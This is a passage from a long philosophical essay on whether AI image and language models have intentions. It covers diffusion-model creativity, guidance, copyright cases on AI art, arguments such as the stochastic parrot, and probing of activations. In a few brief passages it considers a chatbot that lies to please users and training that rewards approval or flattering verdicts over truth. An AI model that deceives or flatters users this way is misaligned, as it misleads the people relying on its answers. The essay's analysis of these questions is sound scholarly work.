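The same thing happens with real pictures. For any finite training set, the best guess is a weighted average of all the training pictures, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy one. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) describe the resulting feedback in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. As the emerging picture gets closer to one training picture, that training picture gets more weight, which moves the emerging picture closer still, until the training picture has all the weight and the generator has copied it.

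So a network that did its training task perfectly could only return its training set, and anything new has to come from the network doing the task imperfectly. In the two-number example, suppose a network kept using the guess that is right for σ = 1 as the noise shrank. Starting from 0.5, it would finish at 0.43, which is not in the training set. Similarly, a language model that minimised its loss without limit on a finite set of documents would reproduce only those documents.

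### How networks fall short in useful ways

Most imperfect denoisers would produce rubbish, so why trained networks produce sensible pictures needs explaining. Kamb and Ganguli studied small convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every location in a picture. For each pixel, such a network can use only the surrounding patch, and it has little information about where in the picture that patch lies. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser under these limits and found that it builds new pictures as mosaics of patches from different training pictures. Each pixel ends up matching the centre of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble.

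Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect denoiser returns only those two. A denoiser that uses only the 3 × 3 square around each pixel can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own square. A picture with a black left half and a white right half qualifies, because the square around a black pixel at the border contains six black pixels and three white ones, but a single black dot on white does not qualify. The number of qualifying patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

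The theory makes predictions about individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures, which were small images of digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. They had tuned only the patch size, which shrinks as generation proceeds. The median r², a measure of agreement that is 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across networks and types of picture.

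The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture turns into a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere.

At least on Dennett's account, that is a good reason not to talk about these networks' intentions. If we supposed that the network wants to draw a pair of trousers, we would predict two legs, whereas the patch formula predicts the third leg and its position.

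This verdict does not extend to every image generator. Many networks also have attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture affect one another. On one such network, the formula's median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 that the perfect denoiser's formula achieved. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to form a coherent object out of the mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli cannot fully explain how it did this, and someone looking for a plan would want that coherence explained.

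Newer work complicates the idea that novelty is a failure. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) cites experiments in which copying became rarer as the training set grew and began only after long training, and others in which models overfitted the objective but still produced new pictures. It distinguishes fitting the training objective from reproducing the training pictures, and both of these from matching the wider distribution that the pictures came from. Engineers usually want the last of these. A network that reproduced its training set exactly would score perfectly on that set but would be a poor model of pictures in general.

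Networks may also differ in why they produce new images. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) cites findings that smoothing a model's guesses makes it interpolate between training examples, much like the network that ended at 0.43. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes work by Bertrand and colleagues on flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. They found that the exact solution again reproduces only training samples, and that the randomness of the training targets is not what produces new ones. The same paper calls it unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalise.

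Whatever the explanation for why image generators produce new images turns out to be, it can't be the training objective alone, because a model that met that objective perfectly would only reproduce its training images. This is an unusually clear case of a model learning a mechanism that differs from what one would infer from its objective.

### What a prompt controls

A caption steers the picture by changing the guess at each step. During training, engineers usually leave out the caption for some of the examples, so that one network learns to guess both with and without text. When a user types a prompt, the program computes both guesses and exaggerates the difference between them:

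guided guess = guess without text + *w* × (guess with text − guess without text)

This is classifier-free guidance, and *w* is the guidance strength. In the two-number example, suppose −1 is captioned "dark" and +1 is captioned "light". At *x* = −0.2 and σ = 1, the guess without text is −0.2, and the guess with "light" is 1. If *w* is 1, the guided guess is 1. If *w* is 2, it is 2.2, which is lighter than anything in the training set. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator from 2022, commonly ran with *w* at 7.5.

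Strong guidance makes pictures follow the prompt more closely, but it also makes them less varied and sometimes gives them garish colours. The program no longer samples from the distribution of pictures with that caption. Someone, usually the developer who set the default, has chosen a closer match to the prompt over a closer match to the training data.

The formula also shows which features a prompt leaves open. If the prompt makes no difference to a feature, the two guesses are the same for that feature, and the second term is zero however large *w* is. The starting noise and the network's training then determine that feature. For example, the prompt "a cat" may barely constrain the cat's breed.

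### Chat systems that make their own pictures

People now often ask a chatbot for a picture instead of using a separate image program. In one arrangement, a language model writes a prompt and passes it to a diffusion model. ChatGPT worked this way with OpenAI's DALL·E 3, expanding a user's few words into a detailed description. The language model might then add the cat's breed to the prompt when the user hadn't specified one.

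In some newer systems, the model that handles the conversation also makes the picture. OpenAI built an image generator of this kind into GPT-4o in March 2025 and described it as autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. Google's Gemini models also produce pictures within a conversation. Some research designs combine the two methods in a single network that predicts text tokens and removes noise from pictures.

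An autoregressive model generates a picture as a sequence of tokens, so everything said earlier about next-token distributions, including sampling, also applies here. But the order in which a program fills in a picture is poor evidence of whether it has intentions. If producing an output one piece at a time ruled out intentions, that objection wouldn't apply to a diffusion model, which works on the whole picture at every step. Yet hardly anybody would say that a chatbot acquires intentions when it passes the drawing to a diffusion model.

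If a user has mentioned that the picture is for a grieving friend, the single network in the newer arrangement can use that information directly when it draws. A separate diffusion model receives only what the written prompt includes. The single network may therefore have an internal state that represents the friend and affects the colours, and researchers could test for it with an intervention.

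### What a picture can mean

Unlike the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain", a picture is not true or false until somebody uses it to make a claim. If a hotel puts a picture of a harbour at dusk on its website under "The view from your room", a guest who finds a car park outside the window has good reason to complain. The same picture on a dentist's wall still depicts a harbour, but nobody is using it to claim that the harbour exists.

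Many generated pictures, then, contain no claim that the system could have meant or failed to mean. When there is a claim, it usually comes from the person who posts the picture.

Grice's "Meaning" compares two cases. In one, somebody shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. In the other, somebody draws the same scene and shows him the drawing. The photograph would persuade Mr X even if he had come across it by accident, so Grice denies that showing it means anything in his sense of the word. The drawing is only lines on paper to Mr X unless he recognises that the person who drew it is trying to tell him something.

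A realistic generated picture fits neither case well. It looks like a photograph, so viewers may treat it as evidence and not ask what anyone intended. But no camera recorded the scene, so the picture is no better as evidence than the drawing. Someone who passes it off as a photograph is much like Grice's man who planted the handkerchief. That person intends to deceive, and the deception requires no such intention in the image generator.

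Even what a picture depicts can depend on its maker. WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* describes Tung Tung Sahur, a popular internet character who looks like a wooden stick with a face, arms and legs, holding a baseball bat. A young Indonesian known as Noxa made him in 15 minutes, with seven prompts to an image generator. The character is a *kentongan*, a drum that people beat during Ramadan to wake others for the meal before dawn, but many viewers abroad see a stick. No convention makes this shape a drum, so the picture depicts one largely because of Noxa's intention and the character's name.

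A picture can also express its maker's choices without asserting anything. A portrait photographer who turns the sitter towards a window and waits for a certain look puts something of their own into the portrait. This kind of expression requires less than Grice's conditions do, because the photographer needn't want anyone to believe anything, but visible features of the picture must result from someone's choices. Courts have considered whether they do in copyright cases for over a century.

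### The prompter as author

In 1884 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a photograph could have an author or was just the product of a machine. The Court defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin". It found for the photographer because, although the camera recorded the image, he had posed the subject, arranged the costume and draperies, and evoked the expression he wanted.

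The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) takes the same approach but concludes that, with the technology generally available at the time, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to hold copyright in it. People can still hold copyright in their own work that is perceptible in the output, in their creative arrangement of outputs, and in their creative changes to outputs.

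To illustrate the point about control, the Copyright Office asked Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with a long list of instructions about fog, light and focus. The image included the spectacles and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt, and it added a human hand holding the newspaper. The prompt did not mention a hand or specify the cat's breed, colouring, pose or expression. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

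Courts had already considered who the author of commissioned work is. Someone who gives a sculptor detailed suggestions supplies ideas, and the sculptor is the author because he turns them into a particular form. But a man who told a printer in detail how to rescale and reprint a set of maps was the author of the result, because the printer only transcribed mechanically. The Office thinks that an image generator is currently much more like the sculptor than the printer. That seems right for a single prompt, given what guidance leaves open.

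The variation between the two cats is weaker evidence than it looks. The Office notes that users of the image generator Midjourney can fix the number that sets the starting noise, so that the same prompt gives nearly the same picture every time. This removes the variation without giving the user more control over the cat's breed. Jackson Pollock couldn't predict where every drop of paint would land, yet nobody denies that he was the author of his paintings. The Office accepts this, and says that authorship depends on control rather than predictability. Pollock had control because he chose the colours, the layers and the movements of his body.

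Repeated prompting is harder to judge. The Office compares it to re-rolling dice until a good result turns up, and the Authors Guild compares it to spinning a roulette wheel. The law professor Daniel Gervais says that someone who goes to a gallery looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one hasn't painted it. Picking one picture out of 600 is equivalent to making about nine yes-or-no decisions (2⁹ is 512), far fewer than it would take to specify everything visible in the picture.

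But a user who revises a prompt can do more than pick among images. If the user sees the cat and asks for a narrower face and a red robe, and the system makes those changes while keeping the rest of the picture, those two features come from the user. The comparison with dice fits a system that starts from new noise each time better than it fits a chat system that can edit an existing picture on request. A user who requests fifty such edits may control a good deal of the picture. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that detailed enough prompts should make the user an author. The Office says that better control might one day change its conclusion.

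A user's contribution is easier to see when their own drawing is part of the input. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave an image generator a hand-drawn mask with roses and asked for a photorealistic version. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the result, but only for the human work still visible in it, such as the outline of the mask and the position of the leaves. It excluded the realistic lips and the lighting. The Office therefore treats some features of a single picture as one person's expression and others as nobody's. This seems a better way to think about intent in pictures than looking for one owner of the whole.

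Courts have not yet settled how far prompting can support a claim to copyright. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts in Midjourney, and then Photoshop, to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) summarises his complaint that photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part, while AI users have to show precise control. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) maintains that Allen supplied ideas and chose his favourite result, and that he could probably have registered his own changes if he had disclaimed the rest. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Allen was still asking the court to overturn the Office's refusal to register the image.

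Ankit Sahni may have a stronger case. He gave a program his own photograph of a sunset and told it to render the photo in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and he sued in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates points out that it is unclear what he could disclaim, since the composition comes from his photograph and he chose the style. But he didn't place any of the brushstrokes, and if they are what make the picture expressive, he is closer to someone commissioning a copyist.

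### The developer and the model

Developers affect every picture their system makes by choosing the training collection, the network design, the default guidance strength and often a house style. The choice of convolution explains why Kamb and Ganguli's networks sometimes produced trousers with three legs, though presumably no engineer wanted that. A manufacturer of photographic film also affects every picture taken on it, and may well intend the warm colours, but it doesn't express anything about a particular wedding. Similarly, a developer's choices can explain an image's general look, but not this cat's pose. In text, those choices raise further questions.

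That leaves the model as the source of whatever in the image nobody chose. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by an AI system he called the Creativity Machine, and named the machine as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The court expressly left open how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool, because Thaler had claimed no human contribution.

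The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal leaves the appeals court's decision in place but does not prevent the Supreme Court from taking up human authorship in a later case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

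The appeals court ruled against Thaler based on what the word "author" means in a statute. It didn't need to examine how the Creativity Machine worked, and evidence of an intention inside the machine would not have changed the result. The ruling therefore doesn't show that machines can't express anything, though people sometimes take it to mean that.

The model does not necessarily express whatever its users and developers left unspecified. In the ordinary sense of the words, the colour of the Copyright Office's cat owes its origin to a network and some random noise, just as the shape of a beach owes its origin to the waves. To count as the model's expression, the colour would also have to depend on something like a choice, such as a state that represents the mood of the scene and for that reason makes a grey cat more likely than a ginger one. If no such state exists, the cat's colour expresses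 nobody's intention, even though the person who asked for the picture chose the cat's pipe.

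## Testing the arguments from training to intent

Experiments can test whether some state inside a system led it to choose a grey cat or the word "Madrid". Many people think such experiments are unnecessary because the system's training already settles whether it can intend anything, but they disagree about the answer.

### "All it does is predict"

The most common argument against intent goes like this when someone writes out all the steps:

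1. Engineers trained the model to predict the next token.
2. A system does only what its training objective measured.
3. So predicting tokens is all the model does.
4. Predicting tokens doesn't involve intending to tell anyone anything.
5. So the model intends nothing by "Madrid is the capital of Spain".

Millière and Buckner use the name "redescription fallacy" for inferring from a model's pretraining that it only predicts tokens, and so can't have sophisticated abilities such as reasoning. They find two mistakes in this inference: overlooking the later training, in which engineers optimise the model for things other than prediction, and mistaking the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does.

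The main flaw in the argument is its assumption that a system does only what its objective measured. The argument also ignores later training, but a sceptic could fix that by saying that a chatbot only predicts tokens and pleases raters, and still reach the same conclusion. For base models there is nothing to fix, because they have had no later training.

A small experiment shows that the assumption is false. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello, a game played with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The network received lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules and no picture of a board. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the researchers could use probes to identify from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate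 of 1.7%. When they edited the activations to change a square, the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. The network also did equally well on games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training. It had learned to keep track of a board, even though its training objective measured only how well it predicted moves.

Showing that an argument is bad doesn't prove the opposite conclusion. A table of word frequencies is also built to predict text, and it intends nothing. The argument is just as bad when applied to the table, even though its conclusion is true there. A network can also represent far more than its training objective specifies without trying to win. Othello-GPT, for example, keeps track of the board, but according to Millière and Buckner there is no evidence that it searches possible continuations for a winning one.

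Arguing from a system's design to its limits isn't always a fallacy. Millière and Buckner point to proofs in complexity theory that certain problems are beyond a transformer under given constraints. A comparable proof about intent would have to name something that intending requires and show that no transformer can compute it. Bratman's commitments have to last, but this requirement doesn't provide such a proof. A transformer runs again for every token, but it can draw on activations it computed for earlier ones, so its design doesn't stop a state that forms at the start of a reply from affecting the end.

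A more cautious sceptic could argue, without claiming proof, that a model is unlikely to have an ability nobody trained it for. This argument has some force for pretraining, in which a model never encounters the consequences of its own words. But some models trained only to predict text have learned to translate between languages and solve mathematical problems. Millière and Buckner add that researchers can often trace such an ability back to the data. For example, a model that suggests plausible chess moves may have read thousands of recorded games. The same data contains a vast number of examples of people informing each other, so a model could well learn to inform people in the same way, at least in outward form.

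### The parrot and the octopus

Emily Bender thinks that a language model learns only the outward form of language. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), she, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors describe a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) They deny that the text has communicative intent behind it, because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener".

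To reach that conclusion, the argument also needs the premise that a model can't learn to do something its training data never included. Both premises have problems.

The claim that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener is false in one sense, because letters, interviews and forum threads are full of people doing so. It is true of pretraining, the main part of most language models' training in 2021, in the sense that the model itself took part in none of those exchanges. Even in that sense, it is not true of today's chatbots, because engineers also train them on ratings of their own replies to people's requests. However, this training rewards winning approval more directly than it rewards getting a thought across.

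Lecture slides by Bender offer some support from child development for the further premise that interaction is necessary for communicative intentions. Babies can't learn a language just from hearing it on television or radio, and interaction is key. But language models learn a great deal of grammar without any interaction. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which models read only sentences with the subject right next to the verb, and still made the two agree when many words came between them. Babies therefore need interaction for some things that can be learned without it, so the evidence about babies can't show that interaction is necessary for communicative intentions.

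The parrot argument gets much of its appeal from a thought experiment published the year before. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It handles small talk well until she tells it about a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will be unable to reply sensibly, because it has only ever connected words like "coconut" with other words.

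As a prediction about language models, this has failed. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that current models often give plausible answers to questions about building a coconut catapult. They therefore strengthen the story so that the islanders might never notice that anything has changed. Even then, most people's intuition is that the octopus's messages have no meaning beyond what the islanders read into them.

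Coelho Mollo and Millière think this intuition is mistaken when applied to language models. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but their statements about it are still about uranium. Goldstein and Levinstein add that scientists infer things they can't observe from patterns they can, and that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what kind of world produces such messages. They have no firm view on whether the octopus would succeed in representing the catapult.

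The octopus is also an odd example to use against *intentions*, because it has intentions of its own. In Bender and Koller's story, it joins the conversation because it is lonely, and it chooses its messages to keep the islander writing. It doesn't know what the words are about, but it still intends to affect her. So the story can't show that a system trained only on text has no intentions towards an audience. At most, it could show that such a system can't intend to tell anyone about Madrid in particular, because it has no idea of Madrid. That would still be enough to show that the Madrid answer fails Grice's conditions, but it assumes the system has no idea of Madrid, which the uranium example calls into question.

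Bender stated in May 2026 that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an argument. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* also quotes her as calling the phrase "a way to make vivid the notion that these systems are not understanding". She seems right. The phrase restates the conclusion that chatbots mean nothing, so citing it doesn't support that conclusion, and objecting to it doesn't address the reasons for that conclusion.

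Bender also concedes that models trained on both images and text are a different case. A model that has learned which photographs go with the word "Madrid" has connected the word to something other than words. This matters a good deal for the octopus argument, because leading commercial models now take images as well as text. It doesn't affect the point about listeners, because matching captions to photographs gives a model no more practice at telling people things than reading does.

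Goldstein and Levinstein have four replies to the parrot argument:

- People also learn a lot by picking up statistical patterns, and nobody concludes that people understand nothing.
- Representing the world can be a means of predicting text, just as some grasp of physics helps in predicting the next word of a physics textbook.
- Models have abilities that nobody trained them for, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt.
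- Researchers have found structured representations inside models, as they did in Othello-GPT.

These are good reasons to doubt that a language model merely parrots facts about geography, but none of them bears on whether it is telling a listener anything. Someone who mutters facts about Spain while alone can understand them without telling them to anyone.

### Predicting people who have aims

One argument for intent also starts from the idea that representation is a means of prediction. What people write depends on what they are trying to do, so a model that predicts their words well will come to represent their aims. Those representations will affect what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what the person writes. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas makes a similar argument in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), and concludes that language models are models of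 intentional communication "in a specific, narrow sense".

A made-up example shows why prediction might require this. Suppose that 80% of the people who write "The capital of Spain is" on some website are sincere, and continue with "Madrid" with probability 0.99. The other 20% are joking, and continue with "Madrid" with probability 0.1. Without further information, the best forecast for "Madrid" is

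0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.81.

Now suppose the writer has just said "Trust me, I failed geography twice", and jokers are ten times as likely as sincere writers to say this. The sincere writers keep their weight of 0.8, and the jokers' weight rises from 0.2 to 2. Dividing by the new total of 2.8 gives

(0.8 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.1) / 2.8 = 0.35.

The phrase lowers the forecast because it is evidence that the writer is joking, which now has probability 0.71. It contains no information about Spain. If we count only whether the next word is "Madrid", a model that ignored the phrase and stuck to 0.81 would have an average loss of 1.15 nats here, compared with 0.65 for a model that took it into account. Pretraining therefore pushes models fairly strongly towards using such clues.

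A model could also reach 0.35 by memorising what tends to follow this phrase, without representing jokers. But with 50 phrases that hint at joking and 200 questions of fact, it would have to memorise 10,000 forecasts, one for each pairing of phrase and question. A model that kept a running estimate of whether the writer is joking would need only about 450 numbers, 50 for the phrases and 400 for how each kind of writer answers each question.

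Experiments on artificial data suggest that networks do learn such estimates. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers on sequences from a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode how likely each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. Whether a writer is joking is a hidden state in the same sense. The inference from predicting people to representing their aims is therefore strong, though the mathematics doesn't guarantee it for every model.

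The next step, from representing an intention to having one, is much weaker. A detective who works out that a suspect plans to leave the country can represent that plan in detail without planning to leave. The forecast also differs from an intention because it gives weight to both sincerity (0.29) and joking (0.71) without inconsistency. Someone who intends, in Bratman's sense, to inform a reader has already ruled out teasing the reader with a false answer.

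Andreas could reply that a model which is writing, and not just forecasting, does end up settling on something. Suppose the program draws "Barcelona" and adds it to the text. Since sincere writers almost never use that word here, the probability that the writer is joking jumps from 0.71 to over 0.99, and the rest of the reply will very probably continue the joke. The model's guess about the writer now partly guides the text as an intention would. But a person teasing a friend says "Barcelona" because they have already decided to tease, whereas the model settled on joking only after a random draw produced the word. Language models don't always work in this order. A model could be almost certain what kind of writer it is continuing before it produces the first word, but that certainty would have to come from somewhere, such as the prompt or later training.

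### Knowing what someone wants without acting on it

Real models can also represent an intention without acting on it. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares something they made. Both messages in a pair end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the sentence before those words differs, and it indicates whether the person wants appreciation ("I'm proud of this one") or criticism ("Be blunt").

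Kwon trained a probe on some wordings and tested it on others. In all six open models, the probe was 100% accurate at identifying from the activations which of the two the person wanted. A classifier based only on which words the messages contained did no better than chance. The probe was also 99% accurate on the base versions of two of the models, so training to predict text seems to be enough to produce this information, as expected from Andreas's argument. When the message only implied what the person wanted, by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio, the probe's accuracy was between 87% and 95%, compared with 65% for the word classifier.

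In their replies, however, three of the six models held back from offering feedback only 57% to 65% of the time when people wanted appreciation, while the other three did so 82% to 93% of the time. Telling one of the lower-scoring models to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered its rate from 65% to 45%. Kwon then changed that model's activations in a direction closely related to the one the probe had found, and the rate rose to 98%.

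In some models, a state that encodes what the user wants has little effect on the reply unless a researcher intervenes. Such a state can't be the model's own intention, because an intention has to help produce the action. This is a good reason not to assume that a model has every intention a probe can find in it.

It isn't evidence that the models have no intentions, though. A person who sees that a friend wants praise but gives advice anyway has understood the friend's intention and may have a different one. It's also not certain what the intervention changed. In two models it nearly eliminated feedback even for people who had asked for it. When Kwon instead contrasted people who wanted support with people who wanted a solution, changing the activations in the learned direction had no more effect than changing them in random directions. The models were small by current standards, and Kwon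 wrote the messages, mostly from templates.

### What an internal state is for

Another argument starts from the idea that things can have purposes nobody gave them. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump. On the most widely held theory, this is because pumping helped animals with hearts survive and reproduce, which is why hearts still exist.

Philosophers use functions to explain how a state inside an animal can be about something, and in particular how it can be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain usually occurs when a fly goes past, but occasionally when a bee does. If the state were about whatever caused it, it would be about flies and bees alike, so it could never be wrong. But if its function is to detect flies, the state is wrong when a bee causes it.

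Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives functions to a network's internal states much as evolution gives functions to an animal's traits. Weights that reduce the loss tend to persist through training, as traits that help an animal reproduce tend to persist through evolution. Mutations are random, while training adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They think this difference doesn't matter, because either process gives a sense in which the result can work normally or malfunction.

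It is harder to say what the states are for. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's immediate function, which is to predict the next token, from further functions that prediction might serve, such as describing the world accurately. If prediction were its only function, a model could say "Barcelona" without malfunctioning, because a model that says it as often as the writers of its training data did is doing what its training selected it to do.

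Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore put most weight on later training. In their example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods, and engineers adjust the model to make the preferred answers more likely. Internal states that track which city is the capital then persist because they help make answers true. They acquire the function of tracking that fact, so the answer "Barcelona" becomes an error. A network without this training could give the same wrong answer without being mistaken.

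Judges prefer answers that they believe to be true, so a state that tracked their opinions would have survived training just as well as one that tracked the facts, or better wherever the judges were wrong. The frog raises the same problem, because a state that detected any small dark moving thing would have helped it catch just as many flies. The difference hardly matters for the capital of Spain, where the judges' opinions match the facts, but it matters a great deal for a flattering verdict on a poem. Checking answers automatically against a reliable source reduces the problem, but only for questions that have one.

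A base model can already write fluently about Spain, so it may also seem strange that a comparatively short period of later training should decide whether a network's states are about Spain at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière partly answer this worry by arguing that pretraining alone can sometimes produce the right kind of function in limited domains. A thing's history also sometimes determines what it is. A perfect forgery is physically just like a genuine banknote, but its origin makes it a forgery.

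Suppose the argument succeeds, and a state in the chatbot really is about Madrid. That still wouldn't show that the chatbot intends anything. The state in the frog's brain is about flies, but the frog doesn't mean anything by it. Coelho Mollo and Millière are careful to say that they are not addressing whether language models understand anything or perform linguistic acts.

Training might produce a function that is directed at a listener. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that sentences have functions. On her account, people keep making statements because statements often enough give hearers true beliefs, which benefits both speaker and hearer. If a chatbot's sentence belongs to the same tradition of use, its function may be to get the user to believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain, whatever is going on inside the network. Later training may add to this, if judges preferred certain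 replies because those replies had informed them.

That would be a purpose of informing people, but honeybees give us a reason to distinguish it from an intention to inform them, however similar the two sound. Evolution selected the bee's dance because it sends other bees to nectar, so that is the dance's function. Yet few people think the bee has decided to tell the others anything, or that it intends them to recognise what it is trying to do. A state has its function because of its past, whereas an intention must also work together with beliefs and other aims in the present. The function argument may therefore show that a state is about something, and even that it has a purpose involving an audience, but it does not show that there is an intention.

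### Beliefs and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions only if it has both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. Following the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, they take wanting something to mean being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. They think there is a strong case that models have the representations, but that it is an open question whether they have the dispositions.

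Some of Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence comes from games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that an early version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the other role. GPT-4's offers stayed the same, but it accepted a smaller share if it had previously made the offers. Goldstein and Levinstein take such adjustments as a sign that the models can plan around other agents. We would also expect these adjustments if the model were continuing a transcript of a fair-minded player, so by themselves they are weak evidence of planning.

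Programs that work on software for long periods are better evidence of intent, especially because they often write out a plan and then follow it. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this behavior in terms of beliefs about the code, a desire to satisfy the user and an intention to carry out the plan.

They also see three complications. The user sets the goal, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and the system's behaviour reflects pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all at once, with no clear order of priority. The first two are less serious than they sound, because an employee who has been told what to do can still intend to do it, and someone with severe amnesia can mean what they say. The third is more troubling, because it may leave nothing that counts as what the system wants. Millière and Buckner report a related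 distinction, between agency and desire, by the philosopher Patrick Butlin. He holds that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning, and most current systems don't meet that standard.

Goldstein and Levinstein worry most that small changes in a prompt's wording can lead to very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the system as pursuing any single goal. They suggest two possible answers.

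One possibility is that each conversation produces a separate agent. An instance playing chess would want to win and have no interest in the poem another instance wrote yesterday. Such an agent could still intend to inform the user that Madrid is the capital of Spain, because that intention needs to last only until the reply is finished. But within the conversation, the intention should survive changes that don't matter. If asking "Spain's capital?" instead of "What is the capital of Spain?" turned the aim to inform into something else, it would be hard to say that the agent had that aim in the first place.

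The other answer is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe to achieve it. Its inconsistency would then be evidence of lying rather than of having no beliefs. On this view the system still has intentions, but if the chatbot says "Madrid" only because a correct answer will please the user, informing the user is at best a means to that end. Lying can also explain almost any set of inconsistent answers, so testing this view would require an independent way to find out what the model believes.

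Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, which seems right given this evidence. They expect progress to be easier for people who think beliefs are internal states than for people who think behaviour alone decides the matter, because researchers have complete access to a language model's internals. Their case relies only a little on facts about training. Training helps explain how a model could acquire representations, but the dispositions have to show up in what the trained system does.

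### Whether Grice asks for too much

People who deny that chatbots have communicative intentions usually have Grice's conditions in mind. If those conditions are too strict, a chatbot could fail to meet them and still have a communicative intention.

Attah takes this approach in *Do Language Models Lack Communicative Intentions?* (2025). As Millière and Buckner summarise it, Attah argues that the architecture of language models can support communicative intentions on a functionalist account, which avoids Grice's more demanding assumptions. A functionalist identifies a mental state by what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause, not by what it is made of.

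Young children are the usual reason for relaxing Grice's conditions. A toddler who points at a dog, checks whether her father is looking, and points again more insistently is surely trying to communicate. But the relaxed conditions must still exclude dancing bees and railway station displays. They could require a state that arises because the listener seems not to know something, guides the choice of words to supply that information, and leads to another attempt if the listener misunderstands.

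A chatbot can behave as if it intended to inform. If the user responds to the Madrid answer with "So Madrid is in Portugal?", almost any current chatbot will correct the mistake. The toddler's persistence is convincing because we assume that a single aim explains the pointing, the checking and the second attempt. In a chatbot, a single state might produce the equivalent behaviors, or training might have produced three unrelated mechanisms that each predict what usually comes next in a helpful conversation. On a functionalist account, only the single state would clearly be an intention to inform.

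If Attah is right, the fact that a chatbot is a transformer doesn't rule out communicative intentions, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has them either. An untrained transformer, with random weights, has the same architecture as the finished chatbot, yet it produces gibberish and intends nothing. Whether a particular chatbot has communicative intentions depends on which of the states its architecture allows have formed.

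## Looking for intentions inside the model

Meta's Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, and each layer outputs 8,192 numbers for every token. That comes to about 655,000 activations per token, none of them labelled. Researchers look for intentions among them using probes, which read what the activations encode, and interventions, which test whether the network uses that information.

### Reading a state and changing it

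The usual kind of probe, a linear probe, takes the activations **h** at one layer and one token, multiplies them by a table of weights *W*, adds a constant **b** for each possible answer, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(*W***h** + **b**)

Softmax converts any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Researchers fit the probe's parameters, *W* and **b**, on examples with known answers, then test the probe on new examples. If it does well, the information is present in a form that a very simple calculation can extract.

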